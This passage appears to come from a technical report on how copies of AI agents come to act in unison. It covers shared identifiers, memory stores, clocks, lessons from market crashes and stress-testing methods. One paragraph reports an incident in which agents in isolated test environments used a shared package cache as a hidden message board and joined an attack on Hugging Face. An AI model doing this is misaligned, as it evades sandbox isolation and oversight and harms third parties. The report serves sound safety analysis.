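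Two of the 13 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial. The other 11 were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In two-player games, Gemini reached +1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Most of the small models made partial gains in games that reward matching. In games that reward differing, several of them did very badly, and three versions of Google's Gemma scored below −0.5, as they would if both copies usually chose the same option.

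GPT-5.6 Luna's four best games included the one that rewards differing, even though copies with identical prompts cannot beat random choice there. Something must have distinguished the copies, perhaps their roles as Player 1 and Player 2. The scoring was also generous, because each model stated probabilities for its options and the researchers calculated the payoff from those. A copy that writes "50/50" gets full credit for mixing, although Foster's results suggest that its actual choices might be lopsided. The study also had no comparison group that was not told it was facing copies, so the gains may have little to do with that information. Ballestero and colleagues made that comparison with other models and found a difference of about two points.

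Results were worse in games with four to six agents split into two teams. When each agent had two options, eight of the 11 small models scored below the equilibrium in the matching and congestion games. With three options, nearly all of the small models scored below it in nearly every game. DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the two best, fell from 0.51 in the two-option congestion game to slightly below zero in the three-option one. The team games also had different rules from the two-player games, so group size may not fully explain the decline. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the two commercial models because of the cost, so the decline was measured only in small models.

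### Whether another vendor's model gives a second opinion

Buying an agent from a different company may do little to stop a firm from acting like its competitors, since the leaderboard results of Kim and colleagues show that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. In a second test, closer to real use, they had 20 models from five companies rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company raised the correlation by only 0.02, which could be chance. At 0.65, the 20 models are worth about 1.5 independent raters. That figure is probably too low, because any oddity in a human rating affects the gap for every model and so raises the correlation.

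Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. With a different model at each firm, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the power 20). Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so different models could have rejected them for that reason rather than because of shared flaws.

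Newer models seem no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models on judging which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Among the six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation among leading models, since accurate judges are all marked wrong when the key is wrong.

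These correlations concern errors on questions with a right answer. Vendor matters more for choices where no answer is right or wrong. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for giving different answers, two different models gave the same answer 8% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model. Using different vendors could therefore be more effective at spreading agents across restaurants or servers than at correcting their shared mistakes about job applicants.

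### The baseline decides the verdict

Agreement is excessive if it exceeds what independent choices would produce, and there is more than one defensible way to estimate that level. Under a common baseline that uses only accuracy, two models that are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ are both right or both wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). But two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will exceed that figure even if nothing else connects them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data like that used by Kim and colleagues. When they allowed each question its own difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially and, for some pairs, became slightly negative.

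Suppose copies of one agent handle equal numbers of clear and unclear cases. Each copy asks for human help in 5% of the clear cases and 55% of the unclear ones, or 30% overall, and decides at random, independently of the other copies. Two copies given the same case will then make the same choice 90.5% of the time if the case is clear and 50.5% if it is unclear, or 70.5% on average.

| Baseline | Agreement it predicts | Agreement measured | Correlation r | Effective deciders among 1,000 copies |
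|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall rate of requests | 58% | 70.5% | 0.30 | about 3 |
| The rate for each kind of case | 70.5% | 70.5% | 0 | 1,000 |

Which row is right depends on how the cases arrive. If unclear cases reach all the copies in the same hour, as dark traffic lights reached the robotaxis, the first row describes the load on the people who answer. If each user's cases come up at unrelated times, the second row does. The second baseline also helps to judge a proposed remedy. Buying from another vendor, for example, will not spread out the requests if any competent agent would ask for help in the unclear cases.

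The choice of models also affects the result, because the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them fell to the level of noise, since any question they all missed counted as hard. It grew again as the researchers added other companies' models. Copies of a single policy are the extreme case, because difficulty estimated from the copies alone will explain all of their agreement. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent, so a tester learns nothing by adding explanations until the excess agreement disappears.

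One way around this is to estimate difficulty using models outside the group. When Hossain and colleagues used the small open-weight judges for this, the correlation among leading models stayed at 0.47 on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though questions that are hard for small models may not be hard for large ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly sets the baseline for each pair of models by how often the remaining models agree on a wrong answer to the same question.

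People can also serve as the baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Ballestero and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research, and events that surprise everyone raise the correlation, so a fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same questions.

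A tester should therefore report the raw agreement rate and the average rate of each choice, along with the prompts, the number of copies and the situations they faced. The tester should also report how far agreement exceeds at least two baselines, one based on overall rates and one that accounts for the kind of situation. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the baselines on theoretical grounds and then checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them. If it does not, the tester should name the assumption that changes it, such as whether unclear cases reach every copy at once.

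## Finding the shared inputs that make copies act together

After finding that copies agree too often, a tester needs to find out what links them. The usual cause is a shared input, which is anything that several copies receive, such as a record number, a date, a sentence in the system prompt or, in a market, a false news report. Copies can also become linked through a common file store or clock. The cause may look irrelevant. In the most detailed experiment so far, it was a random string of digits unrelated to the task.

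### How a correct average can hide unison

That experiment was the four-agent task of Ezaki and colleagues. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f is the fraction of agents that took part and q is a target, usually one third. The prompt included this formula but no instruction to choose randomly.

Suppose each agent takes part with probability q, independently of the rest. Each choice, written as 1 or 0, has a variance of q(1 − q). The average of four such choices has a quarter of that variance, so the expected loss is q(1 − q)/4. For q = 1/3 this is 1/18, or 0.056. Now suppose that all four agents always make the same choice, but still take part a third of the time. Then f is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the expected loss is

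q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

This comes to 2/9, or 0.222, which is four times as much, even though every agent takes part a third of the time in both cases. With n agents it would be n times as much.

### Rules that turn an identifier into a choice

Each prompt had a line called agent_id containing a random number, written as 32 hexadecimal digits (base 16, where a to f stand for 10 to 15). An early trial suggested that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were basing their choice on this number. Two rules seemed to fit. Under the threshold rule, an agent takes part if its number divided by the largest possible number is below the target q. If q is one third, an agent whose number starts with 2 takes part, but one whose number starts with b does not. Under the divisibility rule, an agent takes part if its number is divisible by 1/q, which is three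 in this example.

To separate the threshold rule from the divisibility rule, Ezaki and colleagues picked 64 identifiers on which the two agreed and disagreed equally often, and tested single agents from six models at targets of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. They scored each rule as the participation rate when it predicted "yes" minus the rate when it predicted "no", so a model that always followed the rule would score 1. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models used thresholds, with scores of 0.62 to 0.80. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards divisibility (0.32), GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules, and Claude Sonnet 5 used divisibility mainly when the target was 1/3. Three of the models followed neither rule when run with reasoning switched off.

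Models from different companies can share such a rule. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices. Adding models from a second vendor may therefore not prevent this kind of coordination, though Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups of mixed models.

### Shared identifiers and time-ordered identifiers

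The group experiment changed only the identifying line in the prompt. The table gives the results for 64 groups of four agents in each condition.

| Identifying line | GPT-6 Sol: took part | Unanimous groups | Loss | Gemini 3.8 Flash: took part | Unanimous groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 39% | 0.067 | 0% | 100% | 0.111 |
| A random identifier for each agent | 36% | 13% | 0.041 | 30% | 20% | 0.047 |
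| One random identifier for all four | 36% | 91% | 0.211 | 32% | 88% | 0.192 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 95% | 78% | 0.385 | 93% | 73% | 0.368 |

When each agent had its own identifier, it could in effect use it as a private random draw, because a third of random identifiers fall below one third. When the four agents shared an identifier, they all used the same draw. The average participation rate hardly changed, but about nine in ten groups were unanimous, compared with about one in five if the agents had chosen independently. The loss was close to the fourfold maximum and higher than the 0.111 that would have resulted if no agent had taken part. The breakdown of the loss implies a correlation of about 0.9 between two GPT-6 Sol agents, so the four were equivalent to about 1.1 independent deciders.

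Identical prompts were not enough to make copies of GPT-6 Sol act together. Without any identifier, 39% of its groups were unanimous, against an expected 33%. Gemini never took part without an identifier. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning often included the argument that identical agents would choose alike, so it was better for nobody to take part (a loss of 1/9) than for everybody to take part (a loss of 4/9).

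The last row shows a different failure. Many databases use time-ordered identifiers, which begin with the time of creation and end in random digits. Read as numbers, identifiers created in September 2026 are about 1/157 of the maximum, so they all fall below one third of it and nearly every agent took part. As with Mori and Johnson's optimistic agents, the average was wrong although the choices were practically uncorrelated. The high unanimity is about what independent agents would produce if each took part 95% of the time. Giving each copy its own identifier would not have helped, because each already had one.

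Ezaki and colleagues predicted these losses from the answers of single agents. For GPT-6 Sol, they predicted losses of 0.197 with a shared identifier and 0.376 with time-ordered identifiers; the measured losses were 0.211 and 0.385. A tester who knows which rule a model follows and which fields its copies will share can therefore get an early warning about group behavior by testing single agents, which takes fairly little compute.

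### Changing one field at a time

To find the field responsible, the tester first sends exactly the same prompt several times. GPT-6 Sol repeated its earlier choice in 92% of cases, compared with about half expected from independent draws, so something in the prompt was determining the answer. The tester then changes one field and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. Giving each copy a different value shows whether sharing that field links the copies, while giving them all the same new value shows whether the field shifts their average.

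**Date.** Ezaki and colleagues created time-ordered identifiers for dates in 2016, 2026 and 2036 and tested them with targets from 1/120 to 1/220. GPT-6 Sol followed the threshold rule in all 12 combinations of date and target, taking part in 95% of cases when the identifier was below the target and 0.5% when it was above. With a target of 1/145, for example, it took part if the identifier dated from 2026 but not if it dated from 2036. If the rule held at that target, every copy would stop taking part in mid-2031, without any change to the software. Adding hyphens to the same identifiers cut the 95% participation rate to 38%.

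The name agent_id suggests that the number belongs to the agent, and renaming the field record_id weakened the effect of sharing it. Sharing the identifier raised GPT-6 Sol's loss by 0.17 under the name agent_id and by 0.09 under record_id, though 59% of groups were still unanimous after the change. Gemini's extra loss almost vanished, but only because its agents mostly stopped taking part. When a prompt contained both a private identifier and a shared record number, the agents followed the private identifier and the loss stayed low. Deleting a private identifier that seems useless could therefore make the agents' choices correlated.

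GPT-6 Sol's choices also depended on irrelevant Japanese subject lines about stationery. The model was more likely to take part if the length of the line, or the character code of its first character, was divisible by three. The researchers picked out these two features from about 20 after an initial run, so they needed to test them on new subject lines. In that second run, the features made a difference of 43 percentage points in Japanese and none in English. The character code may matter only because it picks out five particular colour words.

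Of the 89 predictions that Ezaki and colleagues fixed in advance, 21 failed. The clearest failure came when they numbered the agents 1 to 4. These numbers are very small when read as 128-bit identifiers, so the threshold rule predicted that nearly all the agents would take part, with losses of 0.37 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.34 for Gemini. The actual losses were 0.075 and 0.043. GPT-6 Sol's agents 1 and 3 nearly always took part, agent 2 almost never did, and agent 4 did about a third of the time. The threshold rule also failed at a target of one half, and four of eight predictions failed in a follow-up that changed both the label and the closing sentence. A rule found with one field may not hold for another, so the tester has to use the fields and wording of the real deployment.

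The experiments were also limited in that each ran only once, with single decisions, made-up inputs and no tools. In a separate audit task, identifiers could also make an agent's choices predictable. In the group task, telling agents to choose independently and at random reduced the correlation between their choices but did not remove it.

### Stores that copies do not know they share

Copies can also supply one another's inputs, as they did through the common store in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298 by the digit sum of a number that only its partner had received. The partner had the same task but had not received 861298. The other two agents had unrelated arithmetic problems. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it could list, read and write entries.

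The prompt ended with ordinary advice to keep working through obstacles and "check your workspace again before submitting". Without the part about checking again, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50, in both versions of the experiment. Runs in which both agents gave the right answer fell from 49 to 1 in the first version and from 47 to 0 in the second.

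The step-by-step logs show why. Every agent with half of the computation looked in the store at its first step, when the store was still empty, and its partner typically wrote there one step later. With the advice, 99 of 100 such agents in the first version looked again after the partner had written, while none did without it. Agents without the advice also left an intermediate result in only about half of the runs, instead of all of them.

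GPT-6 Astra's agents appear to have been keeping notes for themselves rather than writing for one another. When the experimenters secretly gave each agent a private store, the agents wrote just as often, although nobody else could read the entries.

Models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents wrote no intermediate results in 100 runs of the first version, so their partners had nothing to find. But when the experimenters put the partner's result in the store beforehand, both agents gave the right answer in all 50 runs. So a model that passes a test with an empty store may still become linked to other copies once another program writes to the store.

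Copies can also overwrite one another's notes by accident, because they tend to give them the same names. In one condition, GPT-5-nano agents read 76 entries that another agent had written. In 61 of these cases, the reading agent had earlier saved its own value under the same name, often "calc" or "temp", and another agent had since overwritten it.

The size of the effect depends on the setup. The tasks named the two halves, C_A and C_B, and the names indicated what each agent should look for. With different wording and a lower reasoning setting, both agents in a GPT-6 Astra pair gave the right answer in only 13 of 50 runs.

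Shared stores outside the laboratory are easy to overlook. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites an incident from July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments noticed one another's traces in a shared cache of software packages and began using it as a message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. These agents were communicating, so this was not unplanned coordination in the sense used here, but someone who left the package cache off a list of shared inputs would have missed how the agents were connected.

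### Clocks and schedules

Copies that start at unrelated times can gradually become synchronized. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, studied this in routers, the machines that direct traffic through a computer network. In 1988 they saw routers on a laboratory network, each sending an update every 120 seconds, become completely synchronized within hours of a restart.

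In their explanation, a weak link between routers is enough to synchronize them. A router sets the timer for its next update after it finishes sending the current one. If another router's update arrives while it is sending, it processes that update before setting the timer. The two routers then finish and set their timers at the same time. Since a group of routers has more updates to process, it takes slightly longer over each round than a lone router. Its updates therefore come a little later every time, until they coincide with those of another router, which joins the group.

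In a simulation of 20 routers, each needing 0.11 seconds per update and varying its timer by up to 0.1 seconds, all 20 were in step after about a day. In a second run with different random numbers, they stayed out of step over the same period. Longer simulations and a simplified mathematical model showed that the change between the two states was abrupt. With a given amount of randomness in the timers, adding a single router could take a network from almost always out of step to almost always in step. A test with a few copies may therefore be no guide to how a larger number would behave.

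Small random variations in the timers do not prevent the routers from falling into step. Floyd and Jacobson found that the variation should be at least ten times the processing time. A simpler safe choice is to draw each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual length. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that the routers fall into step with probability 1 even when their timers vary, but the theorem does not establish how soon. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, the expected time grows exponentially with the randomness and can exceed 3,000 years.

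An agent that starts a job, waits for a shared service and then sets a timer for its next job has the same weakness as these routers. A timer that ignores how long the job takes avoids the drift, but copies that restart together after an outage will stay synchronized. The most obvious risk for agents is that users tend to schedule jobs for round times, which can make copies act together without any drift. Floyd and Jacobson cite network traffic that peaked at the start of every hour as people fetched the latest weather map. This evidence comes from routers and people, so the tester still has to check when the agents' own requests arrive.

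### A checklist

Ezaki and colleagues searched public documentation for identifiers and dates that deployed agents can see, and the list below includes several of their examples. The tester should check the list against the full prompt a deployed copy receives, including anything its tools return.

| Where to look | What copies may share | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Ticket numbers in Zendesk, issue numbers in GitHub, time-based message IDs in Slack and Discord, time-ordered database keys | Give each copy a different value, then give all copies the same new one |
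| Dates | The current date in a system prompt, as in Claude's web and mobile apps; creation times inside identifiers | Repeat the test with dates years apart |
| Labels and formats | Field names, hyphens, the order of the options | Rename or reformat one field and keep its value |
| Text | Subject lines, news items, retrieved documents | Replace one text with another that should not affect the choice |
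| Stores | Caches, scratch folders, memory services | Give each copy a private store that works the same way; otherwise, log who wrote and who read each entry |
| Clocks | Jobs on the hour, fixed retry delays, restarts after an outage | Plot requests by the second, then shift the start times of some copies |
| Standing instructions | Advice to check again, wait, retry or ask for help | Remove one sentence at a time |

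## What past market crashes show about similar automated rules

A record number or a date reaches copies from outside, but copies that trade can also create a shared input themselves, because their sales move a price they all watch. Investors used automated selling rules long before AI agents existed, and the crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010 show when such rules can make a fall in prices much worse, and how much of the damage had other causes.

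### October 1987: a rule to sell as prices fall

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for large investors, such as pension funds, who wanted to profit from rising share prices but limit their losses when prices fell. A computer model calculated how much of the portfolio to hold in shares, and this share of the portfolio shrank as prices fell. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of shares, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. When futures became unusually cheap, other traders bought them and sold the shares, which passed the selling on to the stock market.

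The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, reconstructed the October 1987 crash from trading records. On Wednesday 14 October, the US government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected, and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close, the market was down about 10%. Under a typical portfolio insurance model, an investor would sell more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall. These models covered at least $60 billion of shares, so portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Some traders worked out that the insurers still had a lot to sell, and sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

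On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. Over four trading days it lost 31%, and US shares lost about $1 trillion. That Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures worth $4 billion, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares.

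The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that the bad news had set off mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, which led others to sell. The insurers' strategy relied on liquidity, the ability to sell a lot without moving the price much. The market had enough liquidity for a few sellers but not for all of them at once, which the report called an "illusion of liquidity". The strategy had also helped push prices up before the crash, because pension funds that felt insured bought more shares.

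### How a fall feeds on itself

A rough model shows when this kind of selling gets out of control. Suppose investors with $60 billion of shares sell 2% of their holdings for every 1% fall in the price, in line with the typical insurance model. Each 1% fall then triggers $1.2 billion of sales. Suppose also that bad news first lowers the price by 2%, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers it by 0.5%, an effect called the price impact.

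1. The 2% fall triggers $2.4 billion of sales.
2. These sales lower the price by another 1.2%.
3. That fall triggers $1.44 billion of sales, which lower the price by another 0.72%, and so on.

Each fall is 0.6 times the one before, because

g = price impact × triggered sales = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6

If each fall is g times the size of the one before and g is below 1, the falls shrink and add up to the first fall divided by 1 − g. With a first fall of 2% and g = 0.6, the total is 2% / 0.4 = 5%. If g is 1 or more, the falls never shrink.

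| Price impact of $1 billion of sales | g | First three falls | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.3 | 2%, 0.6%, 0.18% | 2.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 2%, 1.2%, 0.72% | 5% |
| 0.75% | 0.9 | 2%, 1.8%, 1.62% | 20% |
| 0.83% | 1 | 2%, 2%, 2% | No limit in the model |
| 1% | 1.2 | 2%, 2.4%, 2.88% | No limit, with each fall larger than the last |

In a real market, the loop ends when the sellers have nothing left to sell, low prices attract enough buyers, or trading stops. But there may be little warning before a large fall. In the table, raising the price impact from 0.25% to 0.5% adds about two percentage points to the total fall, while raising it from 0.5% to 0.75% adds 15.

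If twice as much money follows the rule, the triggered sales double, and a price impact of only 0.42% is enough to bring g to 1. Investors who buy when prices fall reduce g. If a third of the $60 billion bought shares at the same rate as the rest sold them, net sales would drop from $1.2 billion to $0.4 billion for each 1% fall. With a price impact of 0.75%, the total fall would then be 2.9% instead of 20%. A different vendor's agent helps only if it buys, or at least holds, when the others sell.

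It is hard to say how close the 1987 market came to the threshold of g = 1, because mutual funds and others were selling on the same days as the insurers, and the insurers' share of the fall is uncertain. If their sales of nearly $4 billion caused a third of the 10% fall up to Friday, each $1 billion sold lowered prices by about 0.83%. At that rate, g would have reached 1 if the insurers had sold as much as their models required.

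### August 2007: similar holdings

Some hedge funds use computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds of others to sell short (borrow and sell in the hope of buying them back for less). The two sides balance, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect these funds. But in the week of 6 August 2007 several of them lost heavily, even though the overall market barely moved on the first two days of their losses. Some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month, according to press reports.

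*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same type as the funds used, because the funds do not publish their positions. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday, ending the week down 0.43%. For comparison, its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%. The quick recovery suggests that forced sales had pushed prices away from their usual levels for a few days, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

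Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had sold short. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. On this account, a fund's losses depended on how much its portfolio overlapped with the one being sold, regardless of which software had chosen the shares.

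Borrowing magnified the losses. The simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund that bought $100 million of shares and sold another $100 million short would have lost 6.85% in three days if it had $100 million of its own money, and about 27% if it had $25 million.

The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when a bond market crisis caused heavy losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. By 2007 far more money was invested in such strategies, so a strategy's past safety may be poor evidence of what happens once it becomes popular.

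The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. In a follow-up paper (Khandani and Lo, 2011), they used simulations to date the forced selling more precisely, to 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer stretch on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that some market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew their money from 8 August. If so, a shortage of buyers accounts for part of the damage.

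### 6 May 2010: one large order in a thin market

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the US securities and futures regulators' joint report on the 2010 "flash crash". Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) for about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

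The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but never hold much. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers, they began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Because the mutual fund's program tied its sales to volume, heavier trading made it sell faster, even though much of that trading brought in no new buyers.

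The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and by the end the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Trading was still heavy. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate that about 1.6 million of the day's 5.7 million contracts changed hands between 2 and 3 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased somewhat, more buyers came in, and prices soon began to recover. At its low, the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points and shares had briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

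Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check what was happening. The E-mini's fall triggered many of these pauses at once, and some firms then stayed out of the market. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled these trades. Pausing was a reasonable precaution for one firm but did harm when many firms did it at once, as with the robotaxis' confirmation requests.

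In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of all the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders because these traded most often while holding little. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so it could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. During the fall, the group's holdings responded to price changes much as they had in the three days before, while the response of slower market makers changed. A program can therefore contribute to a crash while behaving as usual, and a monitor that looks only for unusual behavior in each program could miss its contribution.

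### How far sameness explains the crashes

Portfolio insurance comes closest to a case of many computers causing a market crash by running the same program. In the task force's sample of large institutions, which left out individuals and some dealers, portfolio insurers sold $1.3 billion more in shares than they bought on the Monday of the 1987 crash. Net sales were $0.4 billion for firms that trade actively and $0.2 billion for mutual funds, while other pension and financial institutions were net buyers. Mutual funds sold more shares in total than portfolio insurers did, but they bought almost as many as they sold.

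But three portfolio insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of the $4 billion in futures sales, and a single investor following the same rule with the same money would have had much the same effect. American portfolio insurance also can't easily explain the whole decline, because London's share index was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms focused on why the decline was so severe and largely set aside its underlying causes.

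The evidence that similar rules caused a crash is weakest for 2010. The high-frequency traders were not copies of one program, and they look alike partly because Kirilenko and colleagues selected them for heavy trading and small holdings. The mutual fund's order mattered more than their similarity. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being executed. This objection is weak because volume also counts contracts that the same traders pass back and forth.

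A better test compares the order with longer-term buying and selling. During the 13 minutes of the fall, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net and longer-term buyers bought about 50,000. The order accounted for about 35,000 of those sales. If everyone else had acted the same without it, buyers would have wanted slightly more contracts than sellers offered. However, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in the next six minutes, mostly while prices were rising. The order did so much damage before the pause because there were very few buyers.

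### What carries over to AI agents

The loop can arise wherever copies react to something that their own actions change. For example, if shopping agents resend their requests when a website is slow, the repeat requests slow the site further. Here g is the number of repeat requests that one delayed request causes, multiplied by the number of further delays that each repeat request causes. A queue may be worse than a market because a falling price eventually attracts buyers, but nothing similar slows a queue's growth unless users or agents give up.

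Testing copies separately can show how much each would sell after a 5% fall in price, but not how far their combined sales would move the price. The tests also have to include falling prices, because a rule like portfolio insurance produces few sales in a calm market.

AI agents are harder to predict than portfolio insurance in one respect. Portfolio insurance used known formulas, so outsiders could estimate how much selling was still to come. A language model's reaction to a fall has to be measured, and it may depend on the wording of a news item as well as on the price. The model might also recognise a panic and hold or buy, which would lower g, so experiments with language-model traders are needed to find out. Lenders may have forced some funds to sell in 2007, but they cannot force an agent that trades without borrowed money to do so. A developer can also often count how many copies are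 trading, whereas the hedge funds did not know how many others held the same shares.

### What a stress test should vary

- **Common trigger:** Give all the copies the same bad news at once, then spread it over several hours. Try large falls as well as small ones, since some rules do little until the price has dropped a long way.
- **Price impact:** Raise the effect of each sale on the price until the falls no longer shrink, and record the value at which this happens.
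- **Liquidity:** Let other buyers leave as the price falls. In 2010, waiting buy orders fell by more than 99% within a day, so a test with a fixed number of buyers would be too mild.
- **Speed:** Have the copies sell the same total amount over 20 minutes and over five hours, and vary how quickly buyers can respond.
- **Market share:** Increase the copies' share of trading from a few per cent to more than half. At each level, replace the many small copies with one large trader that follows the same rule, to distinguish the effect of sameness from that of size.

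## Simulating a financial market in which copies trade

The tester can next let copies trade in a simulated market, where their combined orders move the price. The tester sets the asset's true value, which nobody knows in a real market, and gradually raises the share of traders that are copies. In one 2026 simulation, the asset is badly mispriced when every trader reads the same false commentary. In another from the same year, most of the damage comes from risk limits that make agents sell on the same days, and the number of different models they use makes little difference.

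### How the market works

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with one asset and 100 rounds of trading. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. These changes test how closely the market price follows the true value. Some traders are language models. In each round, a model trader reads the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value, then buys, sells or holds. The rest are noise traders, which buy or sell random amounts without any information about the true value. A market maker quotes prices at which they can all trade.

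After each round, the price moves with the net orders:

new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / number of traders

The number δ measures how thin the market is. Suppose δ is 0.5 and there are ten traders. If six model traders buy 5 units each and the four noise traders sell 10 units in total, net buying is 20 units, or 2 per trader, so the price rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1.

All the model traders in a run use the same model, so they are copies. Ross and colleagues raised the copies' share of the traders from 0% to 100% and scored each run by its tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. They repeated each setup with different random seeds because the noise traders alone can make one run look better than another.

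A simulation can also make traders behave alike for reasons unrelated to the model. Ross and colleagues gave their traders the same starting portfolios, so the traders ran out of cash or stock at about the same time whichever model they used. Varying the starting portfolios would help testers isolate the model's effect.

### Splitting each trade in two

Copies that all buy an underpriced asset are acting alike, but they also push the price towards its true value. Ross and colleagues therefore split each trade into a corrective part and a remainder:

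trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the trader's usual response to each unit of mispricing. If λ is 1.25 and the asset is underpriced by 20, the corrective part of the trade is a purchase of 25 units. A trader that buys 32 has a remainder of 7, perhaps because it also reacted to a rising price or an optimistic analyst. Correlated remainders leave a part that never averages out, as in the variance formula used for screening. Ross and colleagues call this part the risk floor.

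To measure it, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different amounts of mispricing, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, worked out each model's λ, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated for pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with people's votes on chatbot answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

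The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and the risk floor was 0.010. The ratio of the floor to the variance implies a correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large mix of such models would amount to only about 2.1 effective deciders.

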